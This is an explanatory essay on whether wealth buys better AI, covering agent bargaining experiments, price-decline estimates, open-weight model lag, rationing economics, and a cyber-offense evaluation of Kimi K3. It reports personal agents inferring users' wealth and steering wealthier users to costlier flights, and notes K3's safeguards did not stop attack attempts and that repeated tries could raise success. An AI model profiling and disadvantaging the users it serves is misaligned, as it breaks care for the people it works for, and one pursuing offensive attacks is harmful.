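Most evidence on the cost of using AI for ordinary work comes from the companies selling it. OpenAI says that Astra gets the best available score at most levels of cost in professional and coding tests. It also says that Astra needs fewer tokens and fewer retries per task. If this is right, comparing prices per token exaggerates how much more Astra costs than a weaker model to finish the same job. But a customer still has to be able to afford the first attempt.

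### When one side has the better agent

In Project Deal, an office market, Anthropic randomly gave employees a stronger or weaker agent. Sellers using Opus got an average of $24.18 from buyers using the weaker Haiku, compared with $18.63 from buyers who also used Opus. The averages cover different goods, but individual items show the same pattern. An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 in one run, and a Haiku agent sold it for $35 in another.

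In Anthropic's estimates, an Opus seller's gain was almost the same size as an Opus buyer's saving. If both sides upgrade, the two effects almost cancel, and the price ends up 23 cents higher. Much of the benefit of upgrading is therefore an advantage over the other person, who may then have to upgrade to get the old price back. Opus users also completed more deals, which suggests that better agents create some new gains. The estimated price effects may be too high, because the agents chose their own deals and Opus may have found better opportunities.

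Anthropic concluded, on thin evidence, that people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their Opus run, but at least 20 would have had to for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Opus users also rated their satisfaction with their deals 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, again too small a difference to rule out chance. A larger experiment might find that some people do notice, but many plausibly would not, since someone who sells a bicycle for $38 normally cannot know that another agent would have got $65.

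Academic experiments have tested more models, without human owners. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, collected 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property, and had nine models bargain over 50 of them as both buyers and sellers. The buyer agent had a budget and the seller agent knew the wholesale cost. To measure the effect of unequal models, they compared negotiations where both sides used DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model at the time, with negotiations where one side used GPT-3.5 or a small version of Alibaba's Qwen.

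Sellers with weak agents received 9.5% less on average, and 14% less with GPT-3.5. Buyers with weak agents paid roughly 2% more. These percentages come from only 39 negotiations that every pair of models completed, and the average payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive property must strongly affect them. Because they are percentages of the payment, they also understate the share of profit lost by a seller who has already paid for the goods.

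Weak agents also made worse mistakes. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model agreed to prices above the buyer's budget in 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1, and sold below cost in 8%, compared with 0.5%. Overspending happened only when the buyer had a tight budget. A person with little money might therefore lose more from an agent that ignores a spending limit than from one that bargains slightly worse. The models are now old, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately did little to improve the agents' instructions, so current cheap agents may do better.

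*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a larger study with newer models, found that the stronger agent doesn't always win. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who privately knew how much demand to expect bargained with a seller over a quantity and a payment. They compared the results with what game theory predicts for fully rational players.

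Stronger models jointly created more value. Pairs of top models captured 98.9% of the possible gains, before counting the cost of delay, compared with 91% for pairs of basic models. The basic models also accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, while the top models never did. But the company that built a model was a better predictor of its share of the gains than the model's strength was. When models bargained with others from the same company, the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI, 50% for Google and 70% for Alibaba. Alibaba's top model was the weakest seller against other companies' models, keeping only 27% of the gains.

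Paying for a better model from the same company helped. A buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2% when it used GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5.2 against a GPT-5.2 seller. This agrees with Project Deal, where both models came from Anthropic. Across companies, price and general ability are poor guides to bargaining strength. A rich customer can pay to test several models and pick the one that bargains best, but a consumer group could run the same tests and publish the results for everyone.

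*TERMS-Bench* (2026) found similar variation among 13 agents. Among those that almost always reached a deal, scores for how much of the available gain they secured ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. The lowest-scoring agent in that group also had the highest agreement rate, 99.9%. Closing deals is therefore a poor sign of a good agent, although it may be what users see most easily. Smaller agents struggled to act on information about the other side even when they were given it instead of having to work it out, so better information alone would not have put their users on equal terms.

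Skill at giving instructions may matter as much as the model. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the level of patience set in each agent's instructions accounted for 90% of the variation that the design produced in how agents split the gains. Changing this setting is free, but a user has to know it matters. Each side knew the other's setting, which is unlikely in a real market. The aggressive instructions in Project Deal had no such effect, perhaps because a change of tone gives an agent less information than a number for the cost of delay.

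*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experimental market in which people wrote instructions for their own agents. The results varied more than when people bargained directly. Giving everyone the same agent would therefore leave some inequality, and could increase it if people differ widely in how well they instruct the agent.

An agent can also put its user at a disadvantage simply because others see it as AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players described as AI earned about 18% less than those described as human when the two bargained in mixed groups. The gap appeared even when the AI was described as representing a person. Tests between two agents miss this disadvantage of delegation. The experiment changed only the description, so it doesn't show how real agents would perform.

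Wealth can even work against a user. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) found that personal agents inferred how rich their users were and recommended different flights for the same request. Compared with the fares agents recommended when they knew nothing about the user, the recommended fares averaged $85 more for wealthier users and $51 less for low-income users. The agents could infer wealth even from a user's emails alone. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that buyer agents with larger budgets bargained less hard, and the best and worst average discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points. Rich customers could avoid some of this by hiding their wealth or budget from the agent. The more expensive flights may also be more convenient, so the $136 difference between wealthier and low-income users isn't necessarily all a loss.

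Agents could help buyers who now know much less than sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents questioned businesses' agents before choosing. Consumers came close to the best possible outcome when the search system showed their agents the businesses that best matched the request. They did less well with an ordinary search, in which agents had to write their own queries and go through pages of results. So the benefit depends on who runs the search system as well as on the agent.

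Unequal bargaining is most likely to matter first in business. Liang and Xu report that Walmart uses agents from the software company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. A supplier that loses 2% on one contract may not care, but the buyer gains on every contract. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* describes a proposal to certify agents so that each deals only with others of similar ability. That would protect a small supplier from a much stronger agent, but it could shut the supplier out of contracts with the largest customers.

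### Who uses AI, and who gains most from it

Anthropic's country figures, given earlier, show much heavier use per head in rich countries. Sharp and colleagues cite evidence that ChatGPT use has grown rapidly in low- and middle-income countries, well beyond that of earlier, more technical AI tools, and suggest that its plain-language interface helped. Both can be true because use can grow quickly from a low level. Neither shows who the users are within each country, or whether they have the best model or a basic one. User counts also don't measure how much each person uses AI, so someone who asks a free chatbot for a recipe counts the same as someone who runs a thousand agents.

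Company spending is a rough measure for a similar reason. Ramp's count of companies that spend more than $10,000 a month on AI is based on total spending, which mostly rises with company size. A five-person firm that spends $5,000 a month, or $1,000 per person, falls below the threshold, while a 4,000-person firm that spends $100,000, or $25 per person, is above it. Neither total spending nor spending per person measures what the spending achieved.

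Data by household income would be the most direct evidence on whether wealth buys capability, but it is also the scarcest. Sharp and colleagues list better measurement as the first research need. They suggest tracking how many agents people use in each tenth of the income distribution, and running free and premium agents through the same tests to measure the gap between them.

Free and cheap plans narrow the gap in availability. Companies have a commercial reason to offer them, because a basic agent brings in users who may later pay for more. Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic systems but continued inequality in the most valuable uses. A basic plan may be enough for tasks where a better model adds little, such as filling in a routine form. It could even be worth more to a poorer user than to a richer one, since someone who can't afford an accountant gains help that the richer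 person already had. But people with few alternatives are likely to depend on their agents more, so errors and interruptions in a cheap service would hurt them most.

The best evidence that AI can reduce inequality comes from workplaces. Sharp and colleagues cite several studies, including field experiments with software developers, in which AI tools raised the productivity of less experienced staff. People in those studies worked with broadly the same tool, so the results show that shared access can help weaker workers catch up, but they can't show what happens when one firm buys each employee a single assistant and a competitor buys a hundred agents. The gap between workers inside each firm could shrink while the gap between the firms grows.

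Equal access doesn't always produce equal gains either. A field experiment with entrepreneurs in Kenya, which Sharp and colleagues also cite, found that generative AI had uneven effects on business performance. The benefits depend partly on how well users know the work and judge which advice to follow. Most of the favourable workplace studies involve a person using a tool, and Sharp and colleagues question whether the pattern would hold once agents carry out whole workflows with little human input.

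## How long a paid-for lead lasts

The gap between a customer with $20 and one with $2 million would matter much less if it closed by itself within a year or two. Past prices make this plausible. A model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, according to Stanford University figures in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. If today's best models get cheaper at that pace and a law on access takes years to pass, almost anyone will be able to afford those models by the time it does.

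### How fast prices fall

Estimates of the yearly fall in price run from about 30% to a factor of 900, mainly because researchers measure different things. Epoch AI took scores that well-known models had reached on six benchmarks, which are standard tests for models, and tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could at least match each score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 Microsoft's small Phi 4 scored higher for $0.12. Across all the scores, prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. The fastest falls came in the last year of data, which ended in early 2025, so Epoch AI was less sure that they would last.

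The cost of a job depends on how many tokens it takes as well as the price of each token. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, use far more tokens than GPT-4 did. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a new model uses five times as many, the job costs half as much. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a whole benchmark. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. That estimate covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. When they included every model, the fall was slower by almost half. On the science questions, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range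 fell by a factor of only 1.7.

Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI used a similar method in *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), with five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. They estimated that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of about 13 a year. In one of their examples, reported in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, OpenAI's o3 answered about 81% of the science questions correctly at $0.30 per question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004. Customers get these savings only if they always switch to the cheapest adequate model, and few do. Developers may also train models to do well on popular benchmarks, in which case the price of useful work has fallen less than the price of a given benchmark score.

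*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the price per token for models of equal capability fell much more slowly across the whole market than among the cheapest offers, by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, estimated month-to-month price changes from 21,024 list prices and a capability score for each model. Other ways of handling errors in the capability scores gave central estimates between 29% and 59%.

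The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly over the same period. Customers got more for their money because developers released better models at about the old prices. Half the total fall in prices at constant capability came in two months, February and September 2025, and there was no fall in the first seven months of 2026. Looking only at the cheapest models doesn't fully explain the difference from Epoch AI's figures, because even the lowest price for a model above the January 2025 median fell only 37% a year in Zhu's data.

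Zhu had also estimated the price per completed task but withdrew that result in November 2026. The token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026, so Zhu could not tell from them how many tokens the models had used earlier. The new estimates are consistent with either a rise or a fall. They cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data, so they don't refute the 13-fold figure.

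| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens from the cheapest model with a given score | Three years to early 2025 | 9 to 900 times |
| Emberson and Roodman | Answers at a given score, by the cheapest route | From 2023 to 2026 | About 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole benchmark run at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
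| Zhu | Tokens across the market, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.4 to 2.4 times |

The 5-to-13-fold range is the most useful for someone who wants a particular job done and is willing to shop around, because it accounts for the number of tokens used. The 900-fold figure describes an exceptional case from before reasoning models were common.

### How long a poorer buyer waits

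Let P be today's price of a task, B the most that a poorer buyer can pay, and k the factor by which the price falls each year. After t years the price is P/kᵗ. The buyer can afford the task when this equals B, which gives

t = ln(P/B) / ln(k).

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which reproducing the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it. If the price falls tenfold each year, the job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Someone with $50 has to wait three years, because the original price is a thousand times what they have. The table gives the wait in years for other gaps between price and budget, and for other rates of price decline.

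| Yearly fall (k) | Tenfold gap | Hundredfold gap | Thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 13 times | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 5 times | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 1.67 times (Zhu's 40%) | 4.5 | 9.0 | 13.5 |

Raising k tenfold, from 5 to 50, cuts the wait by only a little more than half. So large disagreements about the rate lead to only moderate disagreements about the wait, unless the rate is as low as Zhu's.

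Prices fall fastest at first, however. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of a new level of performance fell 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later, or 75-fold and 5-fold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. If the rate of decline slows steadily over those two years and then stays constant, a tenfold gap closes in about seven months and a millionfold gap in just over seven years, compared with eleven months and 5.4 years at a constant 13-fold yearly fall. The slowdown therefore hurts those with the least money most. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first developer to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors arrive. A shortage of chips could keep prices high for longer.

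The fall may also slow for technical reasons. Developers often make cheap models by distillation, which means training a model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI expects that below some size a model will be too small to work well as a general agent, however it was made. It also warns that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

Some work can't yet be bought from AI models at any price. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that the spending needed for a given score is finite only if the model can reach that score at all. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own office. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest on its capability index, but none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The formula therefore can't be used to predict when a poorer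 buyer will be able to afford AI work of that standard.

### Catching up with a moving frontier

The formula gives the time until someone can afford today's best AI, but by then the best AI will be better. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the frontier score on its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. Frontier models have also become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost on their benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. On the science questions, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending.

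A small extension of the formula shows how this affects a buyer with a fixed budget. Let F be the cost of a task on today's best model, and suppose that cost rises by a factor of g each year. The best model from L years ago cost F/gᴸ per task when it came out, and the price of the same performance has since fallen by a further factor of kᴸ. A buyer with budget B for the task is therefore L = ln(F/B) / ln(gk) years behind the best model.

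Suppose the best model costs ten times a buyer's budget, the price of a given level of performance falls tenfold a year, and the price of using the best model available triples each year. The buyer is about 8 months behind today, 12 months behind next year, and 16 months behind the year after. The buyer would have to triple their budget every year to stay 8 months behind. Each model gets cheaper over time, but a customer who can always pay for the newest one keeps a lead indefinitely.

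Researchers disagree about whether the rising cost of using frontier models will last. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI's use of compute, argues that recent training methods improve models mostly by letting them make good use of longer outputs, which make every use more expensive. Epoch AI replies that the added cost is temporary for any given task. Scoring about 27% on its FrontierMath test took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, so the cost fell roughly threefold even though the newer tokens were more expensive. Both can be right, because Epoch AI is describing a fixed level of performance and Ord is describing the newest models.

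Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives another reason not to worry about rising costs. At the task length where frontier models succeed half the time, they cost about 3% of what a person would charge, and that share hasn't increased as the models have improved and taken on longer tasks. At this rate, an AI attempt at work that used to cost a firm $10,000 costs about $300. Someone who could never have paid the $10,000 still has to find $300, and may need more than one attempt.

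Falling prices also don't equalise how many agents people can run. If the price of running an agent falls tenfold, a customer with $20 and one with $20,000 can each run ten times as many, so the ratio stays at 1,000 to 1. Falling prices help people who want to build frontier models even less, because training costs are rising. AI chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, someone with a thousandth of a rival's budget would need more than 17 years to afford the compute the rival can buy today.

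### How far behind free models are

Open-weight models give a more direct measure of how long a lead lasts, because no developer controls who uses them. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of early 2026 lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. The lag varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about three months for general capability in October 2025, around seven months for questions about photos of furniture assembly in September 2026, and six to seven months for cyber security in October 2026. These measures are too different to show whether the overall gap is growing.

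The four-month figure may make open models look closer than they are, because it measures how long ago a closed model first reached the same score, and the best closed models have since moved ahead. Over the same period the average gap was 8 points on the ECI, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a similar pattern on another index. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

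Open models have become good enough for paid work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. By contrast, they claim that DeepSeek's R1, which attracted great attention in January 2025, did no economically valuable work.

Kimi K3 is an example of how much a free model can cost to use. Moonshot announced the 2.8-trillion-parameter model in July 2026 and promised to publish its weights later that month. At one byte per parameter, the weights fill 2,800 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a single copy needs at least 35 chips, or 18 if the parameters are compressed to half a byte each. Assuming a chip costs $30,000 to buy or $3 an hour to rent, the chips for one copy would cost between $540,000 and $1.05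 million to buy, or about $1,300 to $2,500 a day to rent. A working system also needs memory for users' text.

A household can't pay this, but it doesn't have to, because a hosting company can run one copy for many customers and charge by the token. Since any host can offer the same model, competition should keep the price close to the cost of the hardware. Publishing the weights of a very large model therefore gives companies, universities and governments control over it, and gives individuals a cheaper service. People who want to run a model at home need a smaller one. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

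### What Kimi K3 could and couldn't do

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared K3's cyber skills with those of closed models in July 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports the results. In one test, models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The other was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

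| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws that let the model run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 (strongest models) |

A user of K3 could close much of the gap on the network attack by trying repeatedly. By the earlier formula, ten tries with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as one attempt with the strongest closed models. But real defenders might notice the failed attempts, and the 10% figure is uncertain because it comes from only one success in ten attempts. K3 never achieved the most serious result on the browser flaws, so there is no evidence that repeated attempts would help there.

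The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less from them. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For offensive work, the practical gap between K3 and a closed model sold to the public may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

### Why customers moved, and why weights can't be recalled

On OpenRouter, a platform for switching between models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell quickly, from 55% in January 2026 to 33% in June, and DeepSeek took a clear lead, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Dawn reports that open models were already gaining before the US restrictions on closed ones, because closed models kept getting more expensive to use. The article also connects growing interest in open models to the restrictions, but those began in June, so they can't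 explain most of a decline that started in January.

Shares on OpenRouter measure use, not spending. A firm can send routine work to a cheap model and still pay Anthropic a lot for difficult work. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, while its OpenRouter share and those of its two rivals were falling. The shift is evidence that cheap models are adequate for much work, but it is weaker evidence that customers no longer want expensive ones.

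Open weights also protect users against losing access. A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls, so the developer can withdraw it at any time, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after a US government order in June 2026. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, their copies keep working whatever the developer or a government decides. A government can ban hosting companies from offering the model or punish its use, but it has no practical way to find and delete every copy. For the same reason, if a published model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can withdraw it. Users can also remove its safeguards by training it further.

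Poorer users' access therefore depends on developers continuing to publish their models. Meta, once the best-known American supporter of open models, has stepped back from them. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if models as capable as Mythos are risky, China won't want them to be open either. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, existing open models would remain available, but their lag behind closed models, now a few months, would grow with every new closed release.

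### When a few months matter

A company with the best model can use a lead of a few months to find and repair security flaws in its own software before attackers have a comparable tool. That advantage ends when a cheap model catches up, and anyone who hasn't installed the repairs by then is exposed. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. When an open model can do this, defenders have days rather than months to patch, and a lead helps only those who can act on it quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that AI already finds flaws faster than many organisations can fix them.

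Financial trading rewards being first even more directly. If a fund uses its model to find an underpriced share, it buys the share and the price rises. An investor who gets the same model six months later is too late to buy at the low price. The fund no longer has a technical lead, but it still has the profit and can spend it on the next model. The same logic applies to patents, well-placed land and long-term supply contracts. This argument is based on how markets work, and the size of such gains from AI is unknown.

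A short lead could grow in AI research, because developers use their best models to build better ones. METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models complete successfully 50% of the time. That length has been doubling every few months. If it doubles every four months, a developer four months behind has a model that can handle tasks only half as long, and one seven months behind less than a third as long. Outside customers can't easily close this gap with money, because developers use their newest models internally before selling them. So far, though, the large developers have repeatedly overtaken one another. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* argues that leads this brief are hard for OpenAI or Anthropic to turn into large profits.

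For much ordinary use, a delay of a few months does little harm. A model that translates letters or explains algebra well is just as useful after a competitor buys a better one, and a school that gets it a year late still benefits for many years. The delay matters more when the need is urgent. A patient whose disease will become untreatable within six months gains nothing from a diagnostic model that becomes affordable in eight months.

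## When a state can stop a good from going to the highest bidder

A patient who needs a diagnostic model this year can't wait for its price to fall. A government that wants such people to have access sooner has to give out part of the scarce supply by a rule other than price. Economists have studied these rules for food, housing, medicine and radio spectrum, and their work helps explain why some goods are much easier to ration than others.

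The American Keynesian economist James Tobin made a well-known case for selective rationing. In *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality*, Tobin (1970) argued that a society could accept large differences in income and still distribute a few essential goods more equally than income, an approach he called "specific egalitarianism". According to *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality: The Legacy of James Tobin* (Dimand, 2003), the other half of his programme was cash for the poor through a negative income tax, which would leave market prices alone. Because Tobin's case for rationing covers only essential goods, it applies more readily to a patient's diagnostic model than to a hedge fund's trading agents.

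### When rationing beats price

Weitzman, in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, turned the question into a formula in 1977. In his model each person buys

x = A − Bλp + ε

units at price p, where A and B are constants. The term ε is the person's need compared with other people's, and averages zero. The term λ is how much an extra dollar matters to the person. It averages one and is higher for the poor, who therefore cut back more when the price rises. Supply is fixed at x̄ units per person. The ideal allocation gives each person x̄ + ε, which is what everyone would buy if all incomes were equal.

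An equal ration ignores differences in need, so its average squared error is the variance of need, V(ε). The market price p̂ responds to need but also to income, and its error is B²p̂²V(λ). The advantage of price over rationing is the difference between the two errors:

δ = V(ε) − B²p̂²V(λ).

Rationing does better when δ is negative, which happens when needs are similar and incomes are very unequal. A higher market price also favours rationing, because income then has more influence on what people buy.

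Nobody can observe λ directly, so Weitzman rewrote the formula as δ = 2V(ε) − σ², where σ² is the variance of everyone's purchases at the market price. Price does better than rationing if more than half of that variance is among people with the same income. If the total variance is 100 and the variance within income groups is 60, δ is +20 and price does better. If the variance within groups is 30, δ is −40 and rationing does better. For AI, the data on use by income that Sharp and colleagues call for would help to estimate the variance within income groups.

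Weitzman left out what happens to the money that buyers pay, and warned that this might matter more than anything else. *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* (Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers, 2023) includes it. The paper studies an authority that has a fixed stock of goods of varying quality and wants to help the people for whom an extra dollar matters most. The authority can't see who those people are. It can only infer this from a label it can check, such as an income band, and from the choices people make when it offers them different qualities at different prices.

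Membership in an eligible group is enough to justify giving some goods away if the group is needier on average than whoever would benefit from the sales revenue, the government cannot simply pay the group cash, and everyone in the group wants the good. The best scheme is then often to give away the lowest-quality versions and charge below-market prices for better ones.

People's choices are a less reliable clue to hardship, because a low bid is a good sign of it mainly for expensive essentials. Someone who would pay only $50,000 for a house that another person values at $500,000 is probably poorer, but someone who would pay $1 instead of $10 for a film ticket probably just doesn't want to see the film. Even for expensive essentials, the best scheme may ration very little. In one worked example, an authority that values a dollar of revenue as much as a dollar in the group's hands should hand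 out at most about 20% of the goods by lottery. If it values revenue twice as much, the maximum falls to about 10%.

When the buyers are companies, as in sales of radio spectrum or oil leases, Akbarpour and colleagues expect an auction to be best, because public money is usually worth more to society than extra company profit. This is a strong argument against rationing compute among large firms. A government could auction it and spend the proceeds on access for people who can't pay. But the model takes existing inequality as given and leaves out any harm from new inequality that the sale creates, such as when one company buys all the compute and uses it to dominate its rivals.

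A government that can tax incomes may not need to interfere with goods markets. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues, 2025) examines when this is true. An earlier version of the paper lists three conditions: extra income doesn't change people's demand for the good, society's wish to redistribute depends only on people's earning ability, and ability is unrelated to taste for the good. AI probably doesn't meet the last condition, since many of its heaviest users are well-paid programmers. If any of the three isn't met, subsidies for poorer users or special taxes on the good may improve on income tax alone.

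### Four buyers and two units

An invented example shows what can happen after the authority has handed out the goods. Four buyers each want one of two month-long passes to a scarce AI model. The rich buyers will pay $100 for each point of benefit, and the poor ones only $10, because they need their money for other things.

| Buyer | Benefit (out of 10) | Most it will pay |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge fund | 8 | $800 |
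| Advertising agency | 4 | $400 |
| Clinic | 8 | $80 |
| School | 4 | $40 |

If the seller charges $300, the fund and the agency buy the passes, and the total benefit is 12 points. The highest possible total is 16 points, when the fund and the clinic each get one pass.

Suppose an authority instead charges $10 and allocates the two passes by lottery. Each buyer has a 50% chance, so on average one pass goes to a poor buyer. The expected benefit is still 12 points, because the agency and the school are as likely to win as the fund and the clinic. The lottery therefore spreads access more evenly but doesn't meet needs any better.

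If the authority allows resale, the even spread disappears. A clinic that wins a pass will sell it for anything above $80, and the agency will pay $300. The clinic then makes a profit of $290 but has no access to the model. Whoever wins the draw, the fund and the agency end up with the passes, as in the sale.

The clinic still prefers this to a pass it can't sell. Sah (1987), in *Queues, Rations, and Market*, found the same in a more general model. The poor do best with rations they can resell, then with rations they can't, then with queues, and worst with an ordinary market. This ranking assumes that the poor would use less than an equal share of the good and own none of the firms that sell it. The rich do best with an ordinary market if they own enough of those firms. A government that only wants to make poor people better off should therefore allow resale. A government that also cares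 who uses the good has a reason to ban it, for example if it wants to limit how much AI capability one firm can buy.

Resale doesn't always undo a lottery. In the example, the clinic sells because it would rather have the cash. But it might bid low because it has only $80 in the bank and can't borrow, even though the pass would bring in $500 of income. In that case, if it wins a pass, it will turn down the agency's $400 offer. The clinic and the fund then end up with the passes, for 16 points of benefit. The clinic wins half the time, so the average benefit is 14 points, more than under the sale or the lottery without resale.

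In *Assigning Resources to Budget-Constrained Agents* (2012), Che, Gale and Kim proved that when people can't borrow, a lottery with resale does better than a market, and a market does better than a lottery without resale. They also found that unrestricted resale attracts speculators, who enter the draw only to sell. Their best scheme taxes resale and uses the money to pay people to stay out if they don't value the good highly.

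Che and colleagues rank markets above lotteries without resale. This seems to contradict Weitzman, but the two models differ in how much one person can buy. Che and colleagues allow each person only one unit, while in Weitzman's model a rich buyer can take many unless everyone is given an equal ration. AI use is closer to Weitzman's case, since one customer may want thousands of agents.

The example also shows what an authority needs for rationing to work. It must be able to stop resale, and to see and count the good, or the fund can get a pass somewhere else. It must also be able to identify buyers, because if the fund enters the draw under ten names, it can expect to win about 1.5 of the two passes. Finally, supply must continue at the lower price, a condition Weitzman credits Tobin with stressing. In the example, the two passes exist whatever buyers pay, but a developer that collects $10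 for a pass instead of $300 may not build next year's model.

### Chips, rented compute, hosted models and weights

The forms in which people buy AI capability meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Good | Can be counted | Buyers identifiable | Resale can be stopped | Supply under a low price cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | At the factory | First buyer only | Difficult after delivery | Falls |
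| Rented compute | Yes | Account holder | Partly | Falls |
| Hosted model access | Yes | Only with identity checks | Accounts partly, output no | Falls |
| Published weights | No | No | No | Existing copies remain |

Chips are physical goods made by a few companies, so a government can count them at the factory and require a licence for the first sale. After that they are harder to track, as smuggling has shown. Legal owners can also rent out the use of their chips, so a limit on who may own chips does little to limit who can use them unless it also covers cloud services. The effect on supply depends on the kind of control. If a licensing authority refuses one buyer while others are waiting, the factory can still sell everything it makes, but a price cap would leave less money for building the next factory.

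Rented compute is easier to control after the sale, because the cloud provider still runs the machines. The provider measures the hours each account uses and can cut off an account immediately. But a customer can open accounts through subsidiaries or rent through a middleman. Customers also resell compute indirectly by running a model on it and charging others by the token. Hosting companies do this openly with open-weight models, so a ban on resale would have to distinguish ordinary business from evasion.

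Hosted access gives the developer the most control because every request passes through its systems, but it can be hard to know who sent a request. In June 2026 the US government required licences before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to foreign persons, including those in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones. Checking identities in advance would have allowed a narrower response, but would have reduced users' privacy somewhat.

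Even perfect identity checks would not stop an approved customer from selling what the model produces. A law firm with the best model can use it to draft contracts for any client who can pay, so the client benefits from the model without having access to it. The output sometimes also helps a rival build a competing model, because developers can train on another model's answers.

Published weights fail the first three conditions because anyone can copy them. But running a large model still takes scarce hardware. Kimi K3, for example, needs at least 18 chips. To limit the use of such a model at scale, a state would have to control compute. Even that would not prevent people from running a smaller model on a home computer.

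### If compute stops being scarce

Rationing is only worth the trouble while a good is scarce. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, a preprint from City University of Hong Kong, asks who benefits when automation makes one good very cheap while another, such as land, stays in fixed supply. Song's model has three goods: the automated good, the fixed one, and a basic resource that people either consume directly or use to produce the automated good. The total income of the fixed good's owners, called its rent, is

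R = (β/γ)(M − qX).

Here M is the total amount of the basic resource, and qX is the price of the automated good times the quantity people buy. The ratio β/γ measures how much people value the fixed good compared with the basic resource. Rent rises only if total spending on the automated good falls, so cheaper AI doesn't automatically make landowners richer. If tokens become ten times cheaper and people use twenty times as many, spending on them doubles, which leaves people less to bid for land.

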